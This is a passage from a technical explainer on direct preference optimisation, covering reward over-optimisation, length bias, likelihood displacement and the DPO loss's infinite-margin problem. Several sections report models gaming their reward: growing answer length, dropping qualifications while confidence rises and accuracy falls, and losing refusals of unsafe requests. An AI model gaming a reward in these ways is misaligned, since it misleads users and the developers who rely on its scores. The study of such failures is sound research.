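Part of IPO's advantage is that its models stayed closer to the reference model at the same β. Comparing the losses at equal KL divergence doesn't fully solve this problem. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised. IPO also didn't protect mathematical ability in the SimPO experiments, where it cut the Llama 3 base model's GSM8K score by more than DPO did.

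### The fitted law

Gao and colleagues found that a short formula described their PPO results, and Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same formula to direct alignment algorithms:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

For PPO, R is the gold reward relative to the starting model's average. For DPO, R is the GPT-4 win rate. The β in this formula is a constant fitted to the results and is unrelated to the β in the DPO loss. A larger α makes quality rise faster at the start, and a larger fitted β makes it start falling sooner. Quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β).

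With α = 3 and β = 1, for example, quality peaks at d = 7.4 (a KL divergence of about 55) and returns to its starting level at d = 20. The table compares this curve with the quadratic 2d − 0.135d², which has the same peak.

| d | KL divergence | R with the logarithm | R with the quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
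| 10 | 100 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 144 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

Around the peak, the two curves differ by much less than the noise in win rates from 256 posts. Rafailov and colleagues report that the logarithmic formula had half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but that a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula. The results therefore support a rise followed by a fall, and the use of d as the scale, but not the logarithm in particular.

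Gao and colleagues used the logarithmic form for PPO and a quadratic in d for best-of-n sampling. Both forms fit DPO, so the good fit doesn't show that DPO over-optimises in the way PPO does. Their best-of-n formula also passed a harder test. They chose it using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the gold score for up to 60,000.

### Newer models and a gold judge

Pythia models are small and old, and Reddit summarisation is a narrow task. But Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on the HH-RLHF dialogues, so it isn't limited to one model or dataset. A bigger concern is that GPT-4 scored the results, while people had chosen the better summary in each training pair. If GPT-4 and the human labellers judge summaries by different criteria, a model could score lower as it follows the labellers' preferences more closely, without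 getting worse.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, avoided this mismatch by using the same gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries and repeated each run with three random seeds. With β = 0.01, a tenth of the usual default, DPO's win rate peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined as the KL divergence grew. The win rate of a version with an added imitation term also peaked and then declined. Disagreement between the labeller and the judge can't explain these declines.

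Of the existing methods tested at this β, only χPO, which adds a stronger penalty on drift, avoided the problem. The paper's own method weights each pair less as its answers become less likely under the trained model, so training on those pairs gradually stops. With this method, the win rate stayed level or kept improving.

The evidence for larger models is less direct. *RePO* (2025) introduces a method related to DPO in which a preference pair stops contributing to training once its margin passes a threshold. On instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the GPT-4 win rate was highest at intermediate thresholds. *RePO* plots win rate against average margin rather than KL divergence, and its loss differs from DPO's, so the result supports the general rise and fall in win rate more than the particular law relating win rate to KL divergence.

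The problem was still current in 2026, when *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) described over-optimisation of the implicit reward as a critical limitation of direct alignment algorithms. Its method adds a penalty for changing the total probability of the two answers in a pair, measured per token. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the paper reports relative gains of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and over 9% on general benchmarks. It also notes that developers continue to use DPO successfully, so the existence of a peak doesn't mean that every run goes past it.

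A developer can't find the peak by watching the training loss, which Rafailov and colleagues found to be a poor guide to win rates. Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, propose two warning signs that don't require a judge. Performance tends to decline when probability becomes less evenly spread among the k most likely tokens at each step, and when those tokens' combined probability falls.

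### Length as an exploited feature

Length is the best-documented feature that DPO exploits. Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit summaries. In both datasets, the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and they became longer still as β got smaller.

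To find out whether the implicit reward was responsible, Park and colleagues measured how much of its variation was explained by answer length. Length explained little or none of the variation on answers from the preference data, but 30–46% on answers that the trained model had written. They conclude that the implicit reward becomes biased towards length outside its training data, as an explicit reward model might.

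Part of that correlation, however, follows from how the implicit reward is calculated, as a sum over the answer's tokens. When the trained model samples the answer, each token adds a positive amount on average, equal to β times the KL divergence at that point. Longer answers therefore have a higher implicit reward on average, even if the model has learned nothing about length. This need not hold for answers from the dataset. The doubling in length is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on this calculation.

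*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes some of the growth in answer length to the DPO loss itself, arguing that the loss is sensitive to length. A modified loss produced answers that were 10–40% shorter and scored better, with the clearest gains in reasoning. If this is right, removing the small length bias from the preference data wouldn't be enough to stop the growth.

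Park and colleagues instead subtract a charge of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the derivation of DPO. The result is the usual loss with one extra term in the margin:

new margin = usual margin + α(length of chosen − length of rejected).

Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The extra term is then 1, so the length difference already accounts for part of the preference when training starts, and the pair's weight in the first update is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the chosen answer is longer and more from pairs in which it is shorter.

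Length regularisation kept answers much closer to the SFT model's length without a statistically significant change in win rate. In a run on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first 10% of a pass over the data and reached its best win rate at that point. Further training only increased length and KL divergence. The length-regularised run improved steadily over two passes. It ended with a higher win rate than the standard run, with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

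This is only weak evidence that length causes the early peak, because it relies on GPT-4's judgments and GPT-4 favours long answers. Park and colleagues cite earlier work on 13B models in which GPT-4 win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in an answer. They suggest that standard DPO's win rate rose quickly because its answers quickly got longer.

Later experiments with looser KL budgets show that length isn't the whole cause. Rafailov and colleagues added the same correction to DPO on the 2.8B model, and the win rate still rose and then fell. They think the correction may have made the decline worse. Nguyen and colleagues found that with β = 0.01, length-regularised DPO peaked and declined as standard DPO did. The correction removes one easy way of widening the margin, but the loss still rewards a wider margin, and training can still widen it in other ways.

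When Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression at different model sizes, answer length explained much more of the implicit reward for the 1B model than for the larger ones. It also explained more when the KL budget was tight. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones.

Whether length regularisation helps depends on the judge. On HH-RLHF, Nguyen and colleagues compared each model's answers with the chosen ones in the dataset. With a reward model as the judge, the length-regularised model won 83.9% of comparisons and standard DPO won 81.8%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 58.0% and 71.1%. GPT-4's bias towards longer answers could explain the reversal, but the shorter answers could also have been worse in a way that the reward model did not detect.

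### When correcting one bias creates another

Correcting one bias may also lead to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together and that each gives some information about quality. Training that penalises one of them still optimises for high reward, so the model may exploit another instead.

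One experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using an explicit reward model and a penalty on every token. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. The model probably dropped qualifications because they made its answers longer.

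Other checks would have missed the damage, because neither accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, nor the measure of flattery changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere. To tell them apart, researchers have to sample answers from the newly trained model and measure features other than the one they corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, including the one by Park and colleagues, and found that none came with enough evidence of this kind.

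Their experiment used GRPO, not DPO. They extend the theory to implicit rewards, and nothing in the length-regularised DPO loss would prevent the same shift, but measuring its size would require an experiment on DPO. Until then, shorter answers and a steady win rate are not enough to show that length regularisation has made a DPO model less exploitative.

### Reasoning tasks

The evidence of a rise and fall is patchier for mathematics and code. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) reports that during DPO training on reasoning, the margin between correct and incorrect solutions keeps growing while the implicit reward of the correct ones falls. The growing margin shows that the proxy is improving, but gives little indication of when accuracy peaks. The collapse of Code Llama to 0% on CodeContests after one pass of offline DPO could be an extreme case of over-optimisation. However, the mismatched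 pairs in that run could have harmed the model from the first updates, and a single score at the end can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some evidence suggests that over-optimisation is not a general problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes several rounds of DPO with a reward model and finds no consistent sign of reward hacking, with only small fluctuations on GSM8K and MMLU. But this procedure improved the training answers between rounds, so it was not offline DPO on a fixed dataset. Stable scores on general benchmarks are also weak evidence against reward hacking, since a model can exploit flaws in how a reward model scores conversation and still do arithmetic as well as before.

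Stronger regularisation during DPO might not help if online training follows. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models trained first with offline DPO and then online, and concludes that a more conservative offline stage leads to more reward hacking in the online stage. Because this hacking happens after DPO has finished, the result doesn't establish where performance peaks during DPO itself.

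Mathematics would suit a direct test of over-optimisation better than summarisation. Researchers could train a model on its own correct and incorrect solutions at several values of β, save many checkpoints, and plot accuracy against KL divergence. An answer checker would replace GPT-4 as the judge and would not favour long answers.

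## Why correct answers can become less likely during training

DPO often makes correct solutions less likely, even though training on them should do the opposite, as in the reasoning runs that *Direct Value Optimization* describes. Several groups noticed this in 2024, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while training reduces the loss.

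The DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, because it depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose the chosen answer starts with a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one with −22, and training moves them to −25 and −35. The chosen answer is now about 148 times less likely, and the rejected one about 440,000 times less likely. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.3, so the margin is 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 8 and the rejected one's had not changed.

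When the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely, because probabilities sum to one. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Most mathematics problems have many correct solutions, so a model can become less likely to write a particular one without becoming less accurate.

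The loss allows the chosen answer's probability to fall, but that doesn't explain why it falls during training, since every update includes a step that raises the answer's log-probability. If a model stored a separate score for each answer and converted the scores to probabilities, an update on one pair would raise the chosen answer's score, lower the rejected answer's score by the same amount and leave the other scores unchanged, so the chosen answer's probability would always rise. But a language model computes every probability from shared weights, so lowering the rejected answer's probability also changes the chosen answer's.

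### Solutions that share most of their tokens

Right and wrong solutions to a problem often share most of their text. Suppose two solutions begin by calculating the number of pens in 12 boxes of 4. One gives 48 and the other gives 46, but their wording is otherwise identical. The tokens before the mistake have the same context in both solutions, so their terms cancel in the margin and don't affect the update. At the mistake, the update pushes the probability of 48 up and that of 46 down. It then pushes the probability of each later shared token up after 48 and down after 46. The model represents these two contexts similarly, so the two pushes work against each other.

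The upward and downward steps on a shared token need not balance. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability. If the model gives the next shared token a probability of 95% after the correct number and 80% after the wrong one, the upward step has a size of 0.05 and the downward step 0.20. The token can then become less likely in both contexts, and the lost probability goes to other tokens. Over a few hundred shared tokens, these small losses can outweigh the gain on the correct number.

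Pal and colleagues (2024) suggested that displacement comes from pairs of answers with a small edit distance, where a few changes would turn one into the other. Their variant of the loss, DPO-Positive, adds a term to keep the probability of the chosen answer from falling.

### Answers with similar representations

Displacement can occur even when answers are short and don't overlap. In each run, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

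| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "No" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "Sure" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | Other forms of "Yes" |

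The last row has one of the largest falls, but it is harmless because the probability went to the same word in lower case or with a leading space. In the first three rows, where the two answers had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Displacement also occurred with IPO, and in models that had not gone through SFT. Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers, large numbers of training examples or the SFT stage. Any of these may make it worse, but it can happen without them.

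Razin and colleagues explain this result by how a language model scores tokens. The model's last layer turns the context into a vector, and each token's score is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO update moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. As a two-dimensional example, suppose the chosen token "No" is (3, 1), the rejected token "Never" is (4, −1), and "Yes" is (−3, 1). The update direction is then (−1, 2), and a small step in that direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in the proportions −1, −6 and +5. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but it still falls, and "Yes" gains the most. Because "Never" is the more negative word in this example, moving away from it also moves the context vector towards agreement.

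For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure that they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H₊ be the sum of the context vectors at every token of the chosen answer, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − |H₊|².

The score is zero if the two sums are equal and strongly negative if they point in unrelated directions. It is positive if the rejected answer's sum extends further than the chosen answer's sum in the latter's direction, which often happens when the rejected answer is longer. The theory treats the context vectors as freely adjustable, which they aren't in a real network, so it had to be tested experimentally.

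Razin and colleagues checked this on two sets of chat preferences, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the chosen answers always fell more in groups with higher scores. In the groups with the lowest scores, it rose. Edit distance did not predict displacement. This counts against edit distance as a general explanation, but two chat answers seldom differ by only a few tokens, so the test provides little evidence about near-identical mathematical solutions.

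A second experiment, in which Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, shows how harmful displacement can be. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of requests both answers were refusals, and a reward model then picked the better one. On the training requests, DPO cut Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out requests. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. Training pushed the models away from one refusal in favour of another, but much of the probability went to compliance.

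Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores reversed the effect and raised refusal rates. Most high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers, which may be why dropping such pairs also helped in Xu and colleagues' safety experiments. The result also suggests that using a checker to build pairs for mathematics gives some protection against displacement, because each pair then has one right answer and one wrong one. But the two solutions can still be very similar otherwise, and Razin and colleagues did not test mathematics. They also note that DPO often works well for general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many cases.

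### Lowering answers that were already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024) described another side effect of lowering the probability of rejected answers, which they call the squeezing effect. It follows from the formula that converts scores to probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability reduces that token's score and raises the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows the result of one step of size 1 on four tokens.

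| Token | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains more than eight, mostly from B and C. If B was the correct continuation, the model is now less likely to produce it, even though the update targeted only D. Lowering A, the most likely option, instead spreads its probability over the alternatives, which is the desired effect.

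When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the step that raises the chosen token cancels this side effect exactly. After the two answers diverge, their tokens follow different text, and nothing cancels it. Ren and Sutherland reproduced the effect in a simple classifier by training it with a negative learning rate. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same setup and reports that several of the effects seen there also appear when real language models are fine-tuned.

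DPO gives less weight to a pair once the margin is wide, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, argues that this often doesn't limit the damage enough. When the rejected answer is easy to rule out, the loss is small, but the gradient that lowers the answer's probability can still be too large. Fixed pairs make this worse because training returns to a rejected answer however unlikely it has become. A model that trains on its own new samples will rarely produce such an answer again, so training lowers the answer's probability less often.

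Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe how these effects might develop over a training run. First, the rejected answer's probability drops much faster than the chosen one's changes. DPO then stops steering the model towards chosen answers and only suppresses rejected ones. Finally, both become less likely, and the probability scatters over answers that appear in no pair. In a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers, the chosen answers became more likely at first and then less likely, while the two answers that appeared in no pair became more likely. Two such answers are too few to show whether the lost probability scatters or concentrates on the model's most likely answer, as the squeezing effect predicts.

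Their explanation compares the gradients of the loss with respect to each answer's probability. The gradient for the rejected answer is larger by the factor π(chosen)/π(rejected), so it is a thousand times larger if the rejected answer is a thousand times less likely. But this imbalance appears only when the gradients are taken with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, they are always equal and opposite, as they are for the scores of an explicit reward model, which Yan and colleagues consider free of the problem. A more convincing difference is that probabilities must sum to one, so lowering one answer's probability raises the probability of others, while a reward model's scores have no such constraint.

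Yan and colleagues also tested DPO on mathematics with two Baichuan 2 models, varying whether the chosen and rejected answers in each pair came from the model itself. External chosen answers were the dataset's solutions, and external rejected answers came from Qwen 1.5 7B. The last two columns show the share of solutions that received full marks from GPT-4.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
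|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| External | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | External | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| External | External | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The 13B results fit the theory. Pairs with external rejected answers, which the model was already unlikely to write, made it worse. When both answers were its own, the rejected answers lost probability most slowly and accuracy rose. The 33B results are less clear, as fully external pairs came second and no combination made the model much worse. GPT-4 also selected the best and worst of the models' own answers for training, so the grading may favour models trained on those pairs. Pairing an external solution with the model's own mistake, as Xu and colleagues often did with Code Llama, brought almost no gain at either size.

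Yan and colleagues gave rejected answers a smaller β than chosen ones to slow the fall in the rejected answers' likelihood. On mathematics, this did better than DPO, IPO and SLiC. In a poetry task with β = 0.1 for chosen answers, lowering the β for rejected answers below about 0.08 brought no consistent improvement. They warn that lowering it too far makes the method behave like SFT.

### When the lost probability collects on one token

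In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) reported a more extreme outcome. They trained Llama 2 7B on lists of answers about driving, ranked from best to worst, with a loss that compares average log-probability per token. On new lists, the trained model ranked the best answer first 99.5% of the time. But when it generated text, it repeated the fragment "textt" almost every time. That token, which the original model had ranked near the bottom of its vocabulary, had received 89% of the lost probability. With the same kind of loss, 14 of 17 base models collapsed similarly, some only after three or six times as much training.

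The cause was a shift in the vector that the model uses to score the next token. The shift was nearly the same for chosen and rejected answers, so it mostly cancelled in the margin. In four collapsing runs, it lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 for both kinds of answer but changed the difference between them by no more than 2.7. Li and colleagues added the shift to an untrained copy of the model and got the same collapse, while random shifts of equal size did not cause it. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's token scores reduced its share of broken outputs on 60 prompts from 100% to zero. These experiments are stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between falling probabilities and bad text would be.

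The squeezing effect alone can't explain this, because it raises the probability of tokens that were already likely. "textt" started much less likely than the top tokens and became the most likely only because the shift kept growing.

Standard DPO also produced a shift, but it was smaller and did not lead to collapse even with three times the usual training. Its outputs still beat the base model's in about two-thirds of comparisons. Standard DPO is more stable because its gradient almost vanishes at a smaller margin between the two answers. It adds up log-probabilities over a whole answer, so with β = 0.1 and answers averaging 182 tokens, the gradient drops to about 1% of its starting strength once the margin reaches 0.3 per token. The per-token loss that collapsed reaches that 1% level only at a margin of 42 per token. SimPO reaches it at 2.4, and it collapsed two base models when Li and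 colleagues tripled the training and updated all the weights. The reference model isn't what protects DPO, since adding one to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse.

### Adding a term that imitates correct solutions

If the chosen answers are losing probability, the obvious remedy is to add a term to the loss that raises it again. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, did this for mathematics, starting from the 70B chat version of Llama 2. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known one, whatever its reasoning. Pang and colleagues also added the dataset's own solution to the correct ones, so that every problem had at least one, and formed ten pairs per problem. They trained on these with

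loss = DPO loss − (α / length of chosen) · log π(chosen | x),

where α = 1 and the reference model was the model from the previous round. The added term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen solution, averaged over its tokens.

Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. On MATH, it rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. Several other runs used the solutions from the first round and show what the imitation term contributed:

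| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the imitation term | 73.1% |

Without the term, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during DPO, and it fell further when SFT came first. Adding the term made it rise. The margin between chosen and rejected solutions grew in every case. SFT alone raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

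Pang and colleagues suggest that preventing the fall in likelihood may explain the higher accuracy. The table gives some support for this, since SFT followed by DPO did worse than SFT alone, and the imitation term helped only when it acted during DPO. But DPO without the term still improved accuracy by 6.2 points, even though the chosen solutions became less likely. SFT gained 9.6 points and the combined loss gained 17.5, only a little more than the sum of the two separate gains. The imitation term may therefore have helped mainly by teaching the model something new, and less by preventing the fall.

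Other results are mixed. In the SimPO experiments, most methods with an imitation term did better than DPO on GSM8K, but the term did not prevent over-optimisation in Nguyen and colleagues' runs. Razin and colleagues found that it prevented the drop in refusals, but removing similar pairs raised refusals further. When Li and colleagues added the term to their per-token loss and tripled the training, 71% of the lost probability still went to one token, but only 2% of the outputs were visibly broken, compared with 24% for DPO-Positive.

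### Why the term helps in some runs and not in others

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* that the same term can help or hurt. They trained Gemma 1.1 7B to solve problems over several turns, during which it could write Python code and read the output. Each pair again consisted of a right and a wrong solution from the model itself, and the loss ignored tokens from the Python interpreter. Before DPO, one version of the model had made three passes through a large set of worked solutions, while another had received only 100 steps of SFT, enough to learn to use Python.

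| Starting model | Benchmark | Before DPO | DPO | DPO with the imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes of SFT | GSM8K | 77.5% | 83.9% | 81.7% |
| Three passes of SFT | MATH | 46.1% | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| 100 steps of SFT | GSM8K | 50.8% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| 100 steps of SFT | MATH | 23.7% | 27.9% | 30.1% |

A model that has barely seen worked solutions can still learn a lot by imitating them. Pang and colleagues also started from a general chat model without such preparation, which would explain their large gain. Imitation adds little for a well-prepared model, and Xiong and colleagues think it does harm by making the model's solutions less varied, which leaves less to learn from in the next round. This is plausible, but the well-prepared model also went through three rounds of DPO, while the other went through only one. With the term, the well-prepared model did best in its second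 round, so part of the harm may come from repeating the procedure.

The third-round log-probabilities are hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning gets worse because the chosen answers become less likely. After 200 steps, the chosen solutions had an average log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it, yet the model without the term was more accurate. By then the two models had written different training solutions, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

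When Lanchantin and colleagues added the term to online and semi-online DPO on mathematics, it made no difference. They point out that the log-probability of the chosen answers had not fallen much in these runs, so the term had little to correct. They also saw a drawback in dividing the term by length, which gives each token of a short answer more weight and can push the model towards shorter answers.

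Frequent sampling probably explains the small fall. In the semi-online mathematics runs, the generating model was never more than 100 steps behind the model being trained. Pang and colleagues also sampled from the current model, but then trained for up to 5,000 steps before sampling again. The refusal experiment showed that drawing pairs from the model once isn't a sufficient safeguard. The size of the updates also matters. Xiong and colleagues found that the model's reasoning collapsed after a few steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, but improved when they ran DPO at less than half that rate with new samples in each round.

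Some of the fall in the chosen answers' probability may also be a normal result of learning. In another 2024 paper, Rafailov and different co-authors trace it to the SFT stage and argue that developers should expect some of it. If SFT has trained the reference model so that the chosen answers are typical samples from it, the average of log(π / π_ref) over those answers equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Their average log-probability must then fall whenever the model's distribution moves away from the reference, even if the change improves the model.

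A developer can't tell from the log-probability of the chosen answers whether displacement is doing harm. Suppose the reference model writes two correct solutions, each half the time, and each is the chosen answer in half of the preference pairs. If training shifts the split to 80% and 20%, the average log-probability of the chosen solutions falls by 0.22, although the model is still right every time. A chosen answer may also be only the better of two poor ones, and a model that learns to write good answers will then make it less likely. To check for harm, the developer has to sample new solutions from the trained model and count how many are correct.

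## What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes that rewards are finite and that the preference pairs cover the answers a model could give. Pairs of right and wrong solutions meet neither assumption. A right solution always beats a wrong one, which would require an infinite difference in reward, and a dataset holds only a few of the many solutions a model could write to each problem.

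### Labels without exceptions

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that wins with probability P has a reward log(P / (1 − P)) higher than its rival's. The difference is 1.1 for a 75% chance of winning, 4.6 for 99%, 9.2 for 99.99% and infinite for 100%. If one answer always wins, the DPO loss on that pair therefore keeps falling as the implicit reward margin widens, and approaches zero only as the rejected answer's probability does. Changing β does not change this limit, because β in RLHF sets how much reward offsets a given move away from the reference model, and an infinite difference in reward offsets any move.

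This problem also arises outside mathematics. Datasets seldom contain a second judgement of the same two answers, so a pair that would have split ten people eight to two appears simply as a win for one answer. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes preferences as deterministic in most cases. If the dataset recorded all ten judgements, the loss on that pair would be lowest at a margin of log 4, or about 1.4, and β would again limit how far the model moves from the reference model.

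Azar and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and proposed IPO in response. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the general objective they started from:

maximise: average Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from a fixed distribution of rival answers, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. With Ψ(P) = log(P / (1 − P)) and Bradley-Terry preferences, the optimum is the one that DPO and RLHF share. This function has no upper limit, and raising a win rate from 99% to 99.99% adds as much to it as raising one from 50% to 99%. IPO uses Ψ(P) = P instead, so the first of these improvements counts for about a fiftieth of the second, and no win rate is worth more than 1. The resulting loss is

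( log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) − 1/(2β) )².

The difference between the two log ratios has a fixed target, 1/(2β). (The form (m − 1)² is the same loss with a β twice as large.)

Suppose a reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the preference pairs compare every right answer with every wrong one. The table shows how often the trained model would be right at the exact optimum of each objective. For reinforcement learning, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

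| Objective | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 29% | 97.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward | 40% | 99.98% |
| DPO | 100% | 100% |

DPO on pairs labelled by a checker therefore doesn't have the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the checker's rewards. The 2023 proof compares DPO with RLHF on a reward fitted to the same pairs, and that reward would also have to be infinite. In practice, an explicit reward model stays finite because its training stops early or its network can't fit every pair. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts Azar and colleagues' concern that DPO loses this source of regularisation by dropping the reward model.

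The table also shows why the argument can't by itself explain worse reasoning. Developers want a model that never gives a wrong answer, so the harm has to come from side effects on other outputs, which the KL term no longer constrains as the rejected answer's probability falls toward zero.

### Whether the infinite margin matters on mathematics

In *Future Policy Aware Preference Learning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Oh et al. (2025) describe one such side effect. They apply the deterministic-label argument to right and wrong solutions, and argue that penalising the wrong solution without limit also suppresses the tokens it shares with the right one.

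Their own experiments don't show DPO failing in this way. They sampled eight solutions to each training problem from GSM8K and MATH, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. DPO improved all three on both benchmarks, by 2.3 to 12.6 points. They also tested DPO on code using pairs built from the models' own programs, which the earlier comparisons of DPO with PPO had not done. On three coding benchmarks, DPO raised the average score of Qwen 3 4B from 32.0% to 40.3% and that of Llama 3.2 3B from 23.3% to 26.1%.

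The loss has the same limit for every β, but β still matters in practice because no run reaches an infinite margin. Oh and colleagues stopped training early, when accuracy on held-out problems was best. A pair's weight in the DPO update falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.01 at a margin of 4.6. At that point, the log ratios of the two answers differ by 46 if β = 0.1 and by 460 if β = 0.01, so a pair's influence on training fades sooner with a larger β.

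Longer training is riskier, but Bradley-Terry isn't the only possible cause. Oh and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 4B with a loss that uses neither Bradley-Terry nor a reference model. This loss raises the per-token probability of right solutions and lowers that of wrong ones. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems dropped sharply after about 14,000 steps, as the right solutions became less and less likely. Any loss that keeps lowering the probability of wrong solutions may have this problem, whatever model of preferences it is based on.

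The evidence for IPO is similarly mixed. Azar and colleagues showed on a small synthetic problem that DPO can overfit where IPO doesn't. IPO also over-optimised less than DPO on summaries. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both methods lost accuracy on GSM8K and MATH when models fine-tuned on mathematics were then trained on chat preferences. IPO's fixed margin limits how far apart the two answers in a pair can move, but its loss doesn't stop them from moving together or limit the change in answers to other prompts.

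### A third answer

Xu and colleagues built the simplest case of an answer that the loss ignores. There is one prompt with three possible answers, and the only pair says that the first is better than the second. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the trained model gives the first answer probability a and the second b, the DPO loss is

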